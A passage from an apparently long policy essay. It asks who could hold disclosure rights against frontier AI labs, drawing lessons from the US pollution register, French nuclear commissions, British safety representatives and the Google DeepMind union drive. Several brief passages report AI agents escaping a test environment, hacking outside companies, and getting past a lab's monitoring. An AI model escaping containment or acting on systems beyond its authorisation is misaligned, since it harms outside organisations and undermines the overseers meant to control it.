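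The studies also mostly cover effects on employees and their companies. Deutsche Telekom assigns systems to its five levels by the harm they could do to staff. A coding assistant that monitors nobody could therefore be at level 1, where it needs no separate rules, even if it regularly leaves security holes in software that customers use.

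## Have disclosure rights made hazardous industries safer?

Disclosure has probably made some hazardous industries safer, mostly where a regulator or a union could act on the information. The best evidence comes from America's register of toxic pollution, France's commissions that monitor nuclear sites, and Britain's workplace safety representatives. In each case the harm is physical, and people outside management receive the information.

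### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later the US Congress passed a right-to-know law that required factories to disclose their toxic emissions every year. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* calls the resulting Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) the most famous example of regulation by disclosure.

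A plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees and makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. By 1 July each year it tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each chemical it released to air, water and land in the previous calendar year, and how much it recycled, burned or treated. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. Anyone can look up a plant in the public database, compare it with others and follow it over time.

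American law lets plants keep little about their pollution secret. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals*, a review of the pollution registers that more than 50 countries and regions now have, that an American plant can claim only a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret. EPA still receives the full version of the plant's report, and the public sees a generic name with the amounts. California's SB 53, by contrast, keeps labs' whole summaries of internal risk from the public.

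The register does not limit emissions. Yet reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and EPA puts the fall over the past 25 years at 54 per cent, while the American economy grew by 75 per cent.

### How much of the fall came from disclosure?

Nobody tracked toxic releases in the United States before 1987, so researchers cannot compare plants' behaviour before and after the law. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) looked for other explanations by studying oil refineries, which use stable and well-understood technology. The refineries really had become cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals or changing their products.

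But disclosure alone did not explain the improvement. Toxic air releases rose and fell with ordinary pollutants such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which the government regulates with binding rules. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also released fewer toxic chemicals, so part of the decline in toxic releases was a by-product of conventional regulation. Refineries were also significantly cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui concludes that disclosure most probably worked by giving state and local governments figures they could use.

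Later declines have similar explanations. EPA reports that air releases fell by 32 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and that electric utilities made the largest cut, mainly in hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Cheap gas and a federal rule on mercury and acid gases led many coal plants to close or fit new equipment in those years, so the register probably explains little of the utilities' cut.

Investors may have added some pressure. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day of disclosure later cut emissions more than others in their industry. Bui objects that every company's figures came out on the same day, so earlier researchers were wrong to treat the price changes as independent events. After correcting for this, she found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices. Another possible explanation for Konar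 and Cohen's result is that the worst polluters had the cheapest cuts left to make.

Even a real fall in the pounds of chemicals released can leave people at almost as much risk as before, because some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, studied states that selected and published the TRI data for their own plants. These efforts reduced the number of pounds released but had little effect on health risks. Companies seem to have focused on reducing the published number, which was only loosely related to the danger.

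Disclosure can also lead regulators to pay less attention to the facilities that disclose. *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities* (Li, 2019) compares similar facilities using the TRI's size thresholds and its 1998 extension to new industries. Li found that regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act were significantly less active at facilities that reported to the TRI, and did not respond to year-to-year changes in a facility's figures. Li sees this as a sensible division of labour, in which the public watches the facilities that report, but it is sensible only if the public can act on what it learns.

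### Reported figures and measured pollution

Plants write their own reports, and the National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* notes that they may calculate or estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA's pollution monitors, which did not always show reductions as large as the plants had reported.

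Marchi and Hamilton also tested the numbers with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of figures. The expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d* is

*log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

About 30 per cent of reported figures should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend to miss this pattern. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. However, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that lead reporting became more accurate.

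Doubts remain about other chemicals. Peng and colleagues calculated coal-fired power plants' reported mercury emissions per unit of fuel energy and found that, after 2009, some plants' figures were lower than even advanced mercury controls should achieve. They had to match plants across two databases by location, and they consider poor estimation methods a possible cause of the low figures. They also cite a Japanese survey in which about half the figures based on direct monitoring were unreliable because the factories had measured too seldom.

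Pollution at least leaves the site, so outsiders can take their own measurements. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an American campaign group, worked with scientists from Johns Hopkins University and a research company to test the air near Indorama Ventures' chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas. The plant emits more ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, than any other in the country. It reported just over eight tons in 2023, twice as much as the second-largest emitter.

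EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk corresponds to 11 parts of ethylene oxide per trillion parts of air. Over five days, the three residential sites averaged 50, 75 and 172 parts per trillion, which is 4 to 16 times that level. Five days of measurements cannot establish lifetime exposure, and they do not show whether the plant reported its tonnage correctly.

Residents had long been able to use the register to compare Indorama's plant with others, and in 2024 EPA estimated that the plant's emissions caused an extra cancer risk of one in 500, twenty times the usual limit. That year EPA also adopted a rule requiring such plants to monitor the air at their fences and control emissions more strictly. In July 2025 President Trump exempted 52 plants, including Indorama's, from the rule for two years beyond its start date. The plant's reported emissions did fall to 6.9 tons in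 2024, but residents could not make anyone enforce the rule, even though the figures were public and alarming.

Residents also depend on the government to work out what the tonnage means for their health. In August, Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the EPA's cancer risk estimates, which communities had used against polluters for decades, were missing that year.

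The TRI grew out of a sudden disaster at Bhopal, but its annual figures for routine emissions are of little use in predicting an explosion. In November 2019 a different plant in Port Neches, owned by TPC Group, exploded, and the authorities ordered everyone within four miles to leave.

### France's local information commissions

Every major French nuclear site has a local information commission. Their federation, ANCCLI (2017), traces the commissions to a 1981 government circular, and a 2006 law on nuclear transparency strengthened their legal basis. According to ANCCLI's guide for new members (2020), a commission's territory must cover at least the area of the site's emergency plan, so it includes the people an accident would affect first.

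*Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire, 2019) sets the detailed rules. Elected politicians, from members of parliament to local councillors, must hold at least 40 per cent of the seats. At least 10 per cent each must go to environmental groups, to unions at the operator or its contractors, and to a mixed group of experts, local businesses and medical professions. If the site is in a border region, people from the neighbouring country also get seats. The operator and the regulator may attend and see the same documents as the members, but cannot vote.

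The 2006 law requires the operator, the regulator and other state services to give a commission the documents and information it needs. It also gives any person the right to request information about radiation risks and safety measures directly from a nuclear operator, whether or not they work for the company, have a contract with it or live nearby.

By majority vote, a commission can refer a question to the regulator or order its own expert study, and the public has access to the results. It must hold at least two full meetings and one public meeting a year, and a full meeting can also count as the public one. If it has not met for two months, a quarter of its members can force a meeting on a particular question, so a minority of critics can put an incident on the agenda. Cordier, Cinieri and colleagues count 35 commissions in *Amendement no CE182* and say that the commissions also monitor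 the environment and take part in inspections.

Funding is a weak point. The council of the *département*, the local authority, approves the budget of most commissions, and the national and local governments agree on how to fund their work. Members are unpaid. A commission that becomes an association can receive donations, and the law also allows for a levy. Local authorities near a reactor rely on it for jobs and taxes, so the politicians who pay for the experts may not want to hear bad news.

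The federation has 3,000 members, half of them elected politicians. Its president told the Assemblée nationale that their job was to demand safety, not to argue for or against nuclear power. This neutrality keeps supporters and opponents of nuclear power working together, but it also means a commission will rarely campaign to close a plant.

The commission at Fessenheim in Alsace, founded in 1977, made unusually full use of independent experts. When the older of the site's two reactors had its third ten-year safety review in 2009 and 2010, the commission hired GSIEN, a group of scientists independent of the industry, to examine the work of the operator, EDF. GSIEN wrote its own report, which EDF was free to ignore.

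In July 2011, four months after the Fukushima accident, the regulator decided that the reactor could run for another ten years only if EDF thickened the concrete base beneath it and added backup cooling, which EDF did. The commission had obtained real access and advice it could trust, but changing what EDF did took an order from a regulator that could shut the reactor. It is unclear how far GSIEN's report influenced that order, and Fukushima would probably have led to a similar one anyway. France has had too few serious nuclear accidents to show whether the commissions prevent them.

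### Safety representatives in Britain

Workplace injuries are common enough to count. Since 1978, any union that a British employer recognises has been able to appoint safety representatives, under regulations made the year before. The representatives may:

- inspect the workplace every three months, and again after a serious accident or a substantial change in working conditions
- see the safety documents that the employer has to keep, and obtain other information they need for their work
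- be consulted in good time about how new technology will affect health and safety
- require the employer to set up a joint safety committee, if two of them ask for one

The employer may withhold information about individuals, and information whose disclosure would substantially harm the business for reasons unconnected with health and safety. Government inspectors must also give workers or their representatives factual information about the workplace. A representative can therefore compare the employer's account with the inspector's and with the machine itself.

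The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl's 1995 analysis of a 1990 survey of British manufacturing workplaces. Workplaces where unions chose all the employee members of a joint safety committee had roughly 5 injuries a year per 1,000 employees, compared with roughly 11 where management dealt with safety alone.

Halving injuries would be a remarkably large effect for a committee, and the true effect may be smaller if, as with works councils, employers who already care about safety are the ones who accept committees. But unions may push hardest for committees in dangerous workplaces, which would hide some of the effect. The estimate also does not separate the effect of the right to information from that of the committees' other functions.

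Differences in reporting also make injury figures hard to compare. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths, but they reported more injuries in total. Deaths are hard to hide, but miners may not report a minor injury, such as a sore back, if they have no union to protect them from an annoyed supervisor. The total alone would therefore wrongly suggest that unions made mines more dangerous.

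Publicity can strengthen workers' influence on safety. From 2009 the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases nationwide about employers whose fines exceeded about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of the press releases. It found that after a press release, other companies within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement.

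But workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that employers comply to avoid costly reactions from their workers, and that bad publicity strengthens the bargaining position of organised workers. Government inspectors, not the companies, supplied the facts in the press releases, so companies could not leave out the worst ones.

### Which of these strengths AI labs' disclosures have

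The table compares what gave disclosure its force in each case with the position of frontier AI labs.

| Source of force | Toxics Release Inventory | French commissions | British safety representatives | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable numbers | Pounds of each chemical, every year | Radioactive discharges and incident ratings | Injury counts, with uneven reporting | Very few |
| Press attention | National and local | Mostly local | Limited | Heavy after an incident |
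| A regulator that can act | Yes, under other laws | Yes, it can stop a reactor | Yes, it can stop dangerous work | Yes, but American fines are small |
| Recipients' right to inspect | None, though they can test the air outside | Some visits, and their own measurements | Every three months | None |

Comparable numbers contributed most to the effect of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), because state governments could use them to set targets and newspapers could publish rankings. In France the regulator mattered more, and in Britain the representatives could inspect sites themselves. None of these strengths was enough alone, as the Port Neches case shows.

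AI labs already get plenty of press attention, as the coverage of Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. Regulators in California, New York and the EU also oversee them, although only the EU's fines grow with turnover. No affected group has a right to inspect a lab. METR has had extensive access, but only because labs invited it.

Each year, a lab could publish useful figures such as the share of changes to its training pipeline that human experts review and the number of times its models took unauthorised actions on outsiders' systems. Both figures need careful reading. Suppose a lab detected 40 unauthorised actions last year and 20 this year. If its monitoring caught 80 per cent of cases last year but only 20 per cent this year, the true number rose from 50 to 100 even though the reported number halved.

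Residents of Port Neches could check the air themselves, and the Philadelphia police could check their own website's records. But if a model is used only inside a lab, people outside may have nothing to measure.

Yearly counts are not useful for the gravest risks. The number of models that have escaped a lab's control and caused a catastrophe would be zero every year until the first catastrophe. Nuclear power has the same problem, and one response is an international scale that rates even minor incidents, which gives French commissions incidents to examine in years without a disaster. AI labs have comparable warning signs, such as break-ins during tests and attacks that get past the monitoring.

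Ranking labs by such incidents would be a mistake, however, because the lab that searches hardest will usually find the most. Unionized mines in the United States reported more injuries than non-union mines but had fewer deaths. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose when it found transcripts it had missed, which would have counted against it in a ranking.

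## Who should hold the right against an AI lab?

No single group is well suited to hold an information right against an AI lab. The lab's own staff understand the models best, but they depend on the lab for their pay and careers. Its customers' employees, data workers and the public know less about the models and have few legal means of acting against the lab. A joint body with seats for all four groups would probably do better than any one of them.

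The most important criteria for choosing who should hold the right are expertise, independence from the lab, stake (how much a group could lose from a bad decision), and legal reach (whether a law can make the lab answer to the group).

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, are trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab. Their main complaint is the military use of AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations, and Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the promise about weapons from its guidelines, and the push for a union began.

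In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the deal took employees completely by surprise. One DeepMind researcher said senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

At about the same time, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. AI Law Wiki's *News-Google-DeepMind-UK-Staff-Unionize-May-2026* (2026) says more than 1,000 people voted in April, but the CWU's own statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), dates the vote to early May. The wiki probably confused the number of voters with the number of people the union would represent, which is roughly 1,000. Nolan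 (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that only CWU members had voted, so the result does not show how many other employees wanted a union.

In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, formally asked Google to recognise them. The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the promise about weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and give them the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google turned down the request on 19 May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". The staff were not protesting about any of these. Google offered talks through Acas, the public mediation service.

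The meetings ended without agreement. A CWU officer complained that management had left them to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. WIRED broke the news, which Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises.

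On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the staff ballot was coming soon and would cover 1,200 employees. Under the committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, at least 10 per cent of them, or 120 people, must already belong to the unions. The unions then need a majority of those who vote, so if half the staff took part, 301 votes would win. If the unions lose, they cannot apply again for three years.

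A decision on union recognition could take a long time. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple store in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee ruled against the union more than a year later in its *Recognition Decision* (2026).

### What a recognised union could learn

If the unions win recognition, Google DeepMind will have to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays, and consult them about training. Steinhorn, whose outlet belongs to a firm that campaigns for workers, reports that management is already arguing that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law largely supports management's position. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from an earlier campaign, was limited to bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

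The right to information has the same limits. Under section 181 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, an employer must disclose information on request if the union's representatives would be materially impeded in bargaining without it and good industrial relations practice calls for disclosure. The bargaining must concern a subject on which the employer recognises the union. The duty also covers information held by an associated employer, so a London company could not refuse just because its parent in California holds the figures.

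A union negotiating pay at DeepMind could probably ask how the company calculates bonuses, and whether software that tracks employees' work affects those bonuses. Asking what the Pentagon does with Gemini, Google's main family of models, would be much harder. Even if a union could link that question to pay, *Part IV Industrial Relations* of the Act exempts information that the employer received in confidence, as well as information whose disclosure would be against the interests of national security or cause the business substantial injury. The employer also doesn't have to show the union any original documents.

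The penalty also suits disputes about pay better than disputes about weapons. If an employer keeps refusing to disclose information, the committee can eventually impose the pay or conditions the union was asking for, but it cannot force the employer to release the information.

A voluntary agreement could go further, because the two sides can bargain about anything. They could, for instance, agree on how the company assigns people to projects and include a right to refuse military work. Google's refusal in May therefore ruled out the option most likely to give staff what they wanted.

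Another British law fits their complaint better and does not require a recognised union. *The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004* let employees elect representatives whom the employer must inform about the "recent and probable development" of its activities. A plan to sell AI to armed forces could well count. The employer need not consult the representatives about its activities in general, and the same is true under Directive 2002/14/EC, which the regulations put into British law.

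A request for negotiations on information and consultation needs the support of 2 per cent of employees, with a minimum of 15 people. If DeepMind's 1,200 London staff counted as the whole workforce, 24 employees would be enough, though the number would be higher if the law treated all of Google UK as one employer. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *The Information and Consultation Regulations*, the standard rules generally apply after six months if the employer refuses to negotiate, but can take up to 15 months to apply if it negotiates and the two sides never agree. An employer that wants to delay therefore does better to negotiate. The employer can require secrecy, but representatives can ask the committee to decide whether that was reasonable.

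### The case for lab staff

Lab staff have the expertise that METR's reviewers had to ask for. They know which safeguards people skip when a deadline is close, and they hear about problems before anyone writes them up. They also have some power to impose a consequence, which an information right alone does not provide. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off for years. A threat by a few dozen researchers to leave might worry management more than California's maximum fine.

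Some evidence suggests that lab staff care about risks to the public as well as their own jobs. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that AI could speed up AI research until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. A copy of the signatory list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

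But the letter is weak evidence that staff would stand up to their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), so engineers who signed were agreeing with their bosses and took little risk. The signatories addressed the government and did not ask any lab to slow down. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, signed anonymously.

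The dispute over the Pentagon deal is a better test because staff opposed a decision that management wanted. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal, and Google went ahead anyway. The dispute also shows a gap in employees' expertise, since people who build a model may know its weaknesses well and still learn about its most controversial customer from the news.

### The case against lab staff

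Many lab employees own shares or options in their company, so they gain when it grows quickly. If an engineer holds shares worth $2 million, and delaying a model by three months would reduce their value by 5 per cent, the delay would cost her $100,000. She might still support it if she thought the model was dangerous, but she has a strong financial reason to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. A claims handler or a police officer does not have this financial incentive.

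The second difficulty is fear of dismissal. BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* reports that a British AI engineer is suing Google over what he says was unfair dismissal after he handed out flyers at DeepMind's offices about its work for the Israeli government. Google concluded that he had resigned, and DeepMind disputes his account. Whoever is right, colleagues who followed the case may have become more careful.

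Contracts can discourage criticism too. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, published her employment agreement, which banned her for life from making negative comments about the company. Steinhorn reports that the company now wants to change such clauses in existing contracts. An employee representative could hardly do the job under such a clause, since the job includes telling colleagues when the company's plans are bad.

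Shared beliefs may be harder to deal with than money or fear, since people often join a lab because they agree with its mission. They may sincerely think the world is safer if their own lab develops powerful AI first, and read a worrying report with that in mind. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic staff were especially devoted to their founder's views. This rival's opinion is weak evidence, but the same could happen at any lab, including DeepMind.

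Resignations make this worse. Alex Turner, a research scientist, campaigned inside DeepMind against an unrestricted military deal and left when the campaign failed, as Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Liguori had been part of the union drive before she left. Each departure draws attention to the issue but also removes a critic from the group that would elect the representatives. After a few years, the remaining voters could be noticeably more content with the lab than those who started the campaign.

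It is doubtful whether a body of lab staff counts as external oversight. The lab would not appoint it, and a British union must be certified as independent of employers before it can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The union's officials are outsiders whom Google cannot fire, but its members at the lab depend on the lab for promotions, bonuses and access to information. A union is more external than a council made up only of employees, though neither would be enough alone.

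### Whistleblower protection

Individual employees can already pass on some of what they know. California's SB 53 protects lab staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that the lab has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large labs must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports.

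British law protects workers in general, provided they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A contract cannot take this protection away, so a clause like Liguori's could not lawfully stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

These laws are narrower than they may seem. A lawful contract that staff consider immoral may not involve any of the listed wrongs. The engineer who is suing Google argues that his emails and flyers to colleagues made him a whistleblower, which a tribunal may or may not accept. In California, an engineer who notices something alarming but does not work on safety may fall outside SB 53's special protection.

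The larger drawback of whistleblowing is that it depends on one person coming across the problem, recognising that it is serious and being willing to risk a career over it. An information right does not need such a person, because the lab must report regardless. The report also reaches people before anything has gone wrong, whereas few people blow the whistle on a plan that merely looks unwise.

The right and whistleblower protection work better together. Suppose a lab's report overstates how much of its training pipeline experts review, and an engineer knows the true figure. If the report goes only to a state office that keeps it secret, she never learns that it is wrong. If it goes to a body that can discuss it with staff, she has a specific false statement to correct and a protected way to do it. Whistleblower protection would therefore supplement the right by making false reports riskier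 for the lab.

### Reaching the lab through its customers

Employees of firms that use the models can more easily be independent of the lab, because it does not pay them and few of them hold its shares. They also see how a model fails in ordinary work, which a lab may not. But their rights are against their own employer rather than the lab.

British law shows a limit of such rights. Under the 2004 regulations, an employer cannot excuse failing to inform its employees by saying that its controlling company refused to provide the facts, so a subsidiary has to get answers from its parent. But the rule covers only companies that control the employer, and an AI lab does not control the insurer that buys its model. If the insurer's supplier or the lab refuses to answer, the insurer can truthfully tell its employees that it does not know.

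Information also gets lost along the way. The EU's AI Act obliges makers of general-purpose models to document a model's capabilities and limits for companies that build it into their own products. At the insurer, that documentation goes to the supplier of the AI assistant. The supplier decides how much the insurer needs, and the insurer decides how much to tell the works council. If each of the three companies passes on 70 per cent of the relevant facts it has, the council receives

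*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 per cent*

and the missing two-thirds probably include the most awkward facts.

The insurer could try to fix this in its contract by requiring the supplier to answer the council's questions. A large bank might manage that, but a firm with 60 employees has no bargaining power against a frontier lab and will have to accept its standard terms. The insurer also may not want to ask, because once management has chosen a product, detailed questions about its faults can only make the choice look worse.

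A direct right against the lab would remove these obstacles but create a practical one. If 5,000 works councils each sent a lab one set of questions every three months, the lab would have to answer 20,000 sets a year, many of them almost identical. A union federation could hold the right on behalf of all the councils, send one set of questions and share the answers. The federation would have less contact with claims handlers than the councils do, so it would need a reliable way to collect what they notice.

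Employee representatives would also be biased, since they have good reason to care most about jobs, workload and monitoring. They might object to a safe model that replaces many of their members but not to a dangerous one that doesn't. They also have little reason to ask about a model the lab uses only internally, even though it may be writing the code for the next product their employer buys.

### Data workers

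Data workers know which answers a lab tells them to prefer and how quickly they have to decide. If a lab tells the public that trained people carefully check its models' medical answers, workers who had 40 seconds to check each answer can contradict it.

The contractor's workers are otherwise in a weak position, because the lab can move its work to another contractor if they become troublesome. They depend on the lab almost as much as its own staff do, but lack the scarce skills that make DeepMind's researchers hard to replace. Many would be reluctant to stand for election to a body that publicly criticises their employer's biggest client. Contracts can also be short, so a representative might lose the job, and therefore the seat, before the first report arrives.

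Legal reach is the largest problem, because the workers may be in Nairobi or Manila and their employer, the contractor, may know nothing about the model. But in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former Facebook content moderators to sue Meta in Kenya, although another company had employed them. The court decided only that Kenyan courts could hear the case, which concerned dismissals and working conditions rather than a right to information. Still, the decision shows that a foreign company is not necessarily beyond the reach of local workers.

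A legislature could give the right to everyone who does a substantial amount of work on a lab's training data, regardless of who employs them. The lab would then have to find out who these people are, which some labs may not know. An international union or an association of data workers would probably have to represent them, since they don't all share a workplace.

### Who would speak for the public?

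The public has the widest stake, because a catastrophe would affect people who have never used a model. Some members of the public also have useful expertise. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One of them, the AI model host Hugging Face, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing.

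Choosing representatives for the people an AI model affects is harder than choosing them for a nuclear plant's neighbours. French commissions can draw on councillors elected by the plant's neighbours, but the people affected by an AI model do not all live in one area. A legislature could appoint the representatives, which would give the appointees some democratic authority, but a government that wants its country to lead in AI might choose people who ask few questions.

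Consumer, civil liberties and AI safety groups could nominate members instead. These groups often have expertise and would keep working on the subject between meetings. Someone would still have to decide which groups qualify, and a group that accepts money from a lab or its major shareholders should not qualify.

A third option is to choose ordinary people by lottery, as some countries do for citizens' assemblies. Neither the lab nor the government could pack such a panel. But small groups can easily miss out. If 1 per cent of adults do a kind of work that a model affects severely, the chance that a panel of 50 includes none of them is

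*0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 per cent*

A lottery would therefore suit the seats for the general public but not those for a small group with a particular stake. Members chosen by lottery would also need time to learn, and replacing the panel every year would mean repeatedly starting again. Combining nominated groups with members chosen by lottery for three- or four-year terms would be a reasonable compromise.

### Reaching a foreign lab

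Most frontier labs are American, so other countries need some legal connection to them, and an office is the simplest one. Britain's 2004 regulations apply to companies with their head office, registered office or principal place of business in Great Britain, so DeepMind, which is based in London, is unusually easy to reach. A lab with only a small sales team in the country would be much harder to reach.

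EU law on European Works Councils treats a multinational's representative or subsidiary in the EU as its central management if its headquarters are outside the EU. In a 2004 case involving the logistics group Kühne & Nagel, the Swiss parent would not supply the information that employees needed to set up a council. The European Court of Justice held that the German subsidiary had to request the information from the group's other companies in the EU, and that they had to provide it. The ruling helped the employees get around an uncooperative parent, but only for information that some company in the EU had. A similar rule for AI labs might not reach a lab's plans for its internal models, which may exist only in San Francisco.

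Selling in a country is a stronger connection. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is, and generally requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. A legislature could allow a lab to sell models in its country only if the lab also reports on its internal ones. This would cover information held in San Francisco, because a lab that refused to report could lose its customers in that country.

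How well that works depends on the size of the market. A lab would think hard before leaving the EU, but a country that brings in €20 million a year could have less influence. A lab would be unlikely to leave such a country over the cost of one more report, but it might if it feared that the report would leak to rivals. Smaller countries would therefore do better to act together or copy a larger market's rules, so that a lab can send much the same report to all of them.

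### A joint body

The table compares the four groups on the criteria of expertise, independence, stake and legal reach.

| Group | Expertise | Independence from the lab | Stake | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | High on models, lower on contracts and strategy | Low, but higher with an outside union | Jobs, careers and the value of their shares | Good where the lab has an office and local law is strong |
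| Employees of customers | Good on how models fail at work | High | Jobs, workload and monitoring | Stops at their employer |
| Data workers | Good on training material | Low, because the lab can change contractors | Health, pay and loss of work | Usually stops at the contractor |
| The public | Uneven, but sometimes excellent | High, if the lab does not fund or choose the representatives | Widest, including catastrophic harm | None of its own |

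If a legislature could give the right to only one holder, a union federation representing employees of the lab's customers would be the safest choice. It would be independent and permanent. Lab staff would understand the reports better, but the federation could hire experts to fill gaps in its members' knowledge more easily than lab staff could become independent.

A joint body would avoid having to choose one group to hold the right. Lab staff could point out what a report leaves out, and the other members could say so in public without risking their jobs. Data workers and customers' employees could compare the lab's claims with what they see at work. Lab staff should hold a minority of the seats, so that people with shares in the lab cannot control the agenda. Lab staff should also be able to speak to the other members in confidence.

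The groups would often disagree. Suppose a lab plans to release a model that finds security flaws in software but could also replace many programmers. Programmers who work for the lab's customers might want to delay the release, while a hospital that has just suffered a cyberattack might want the model immediately. This disagreement could deadlock a body with a veto, because it has to reach a single decision. With an information right, all the members receive the same facts and each group can act on them separately. The programmers' union can start negotiating over retraining while the hospital asks how soon it can have the model.

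## How would the law have to be written, and would another check do better?

To work against an AI lab, an information right would need fixed reporting dates, a list of required figures, independent experts, time to object, and fines that grow with the lab's turnover. A regulator that can block a model would do more to prevent a catastrophe. But a body of affected people could expose some of the failures of regulators and auditors.

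### Two proposals written for employers

Two existing proposals contain much of what such a law would need, although both cover only employers' treatment of their own workers. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), a draft from Britain's federation of trade unions, would make employers assess the risks of AI at work, consult staff directly, and keep a register of AI systems used for high-risk decisions. It would also extend unions' rights under the 1992 Act to the deployment of AI.

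The bill lists decisions that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise, so workers don't have to produce evidence that only the employer has. This feature would suit a law on labs especially well. But the bill covers only decisions that an employer or its agent makes about employees, workers or jobseekers. It would apply to a lab that used a model to choose whom to promote, but not to one that used the same model to train its successor. The bill's definition of the AI "value chain" includes training and testing a model, but its transparency duties fall on employers and those acting for them. The insurer's staff would therefore gain no direct claim on the lab.

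In *Regulating AI at Work*, a 2026 policy blueprint from Oxford University, Adams-Prassl goes into more detail on disclosure. Employers would keep worker representatives informed about every system that monitors, evaluates or manages staff, including its inputs, the weight given to each, and who supplied the software. Employers would have a month to answer further questions.

Employers would also assess each year how these systems affect working conditions. The assessment would have to describe what workers said and what the employer changed in response. Employers would publish a redacted version and give the full text to worker representatives and regulators. Representatives could sue on behalf of groups of workers.

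Much of this could apply to labs, but the blueprint covers only algorithmic management, so a model that writes code or does AI research falls outside it. Workers would learn the supplier's name, but the supplier would have no duties to them. The blueprint doesn't provide for a waiting period, an expert paid by the employer or a scale of penalties. A yearly assessment could miss a generation of internal models.

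### Dates, triggers and required figures

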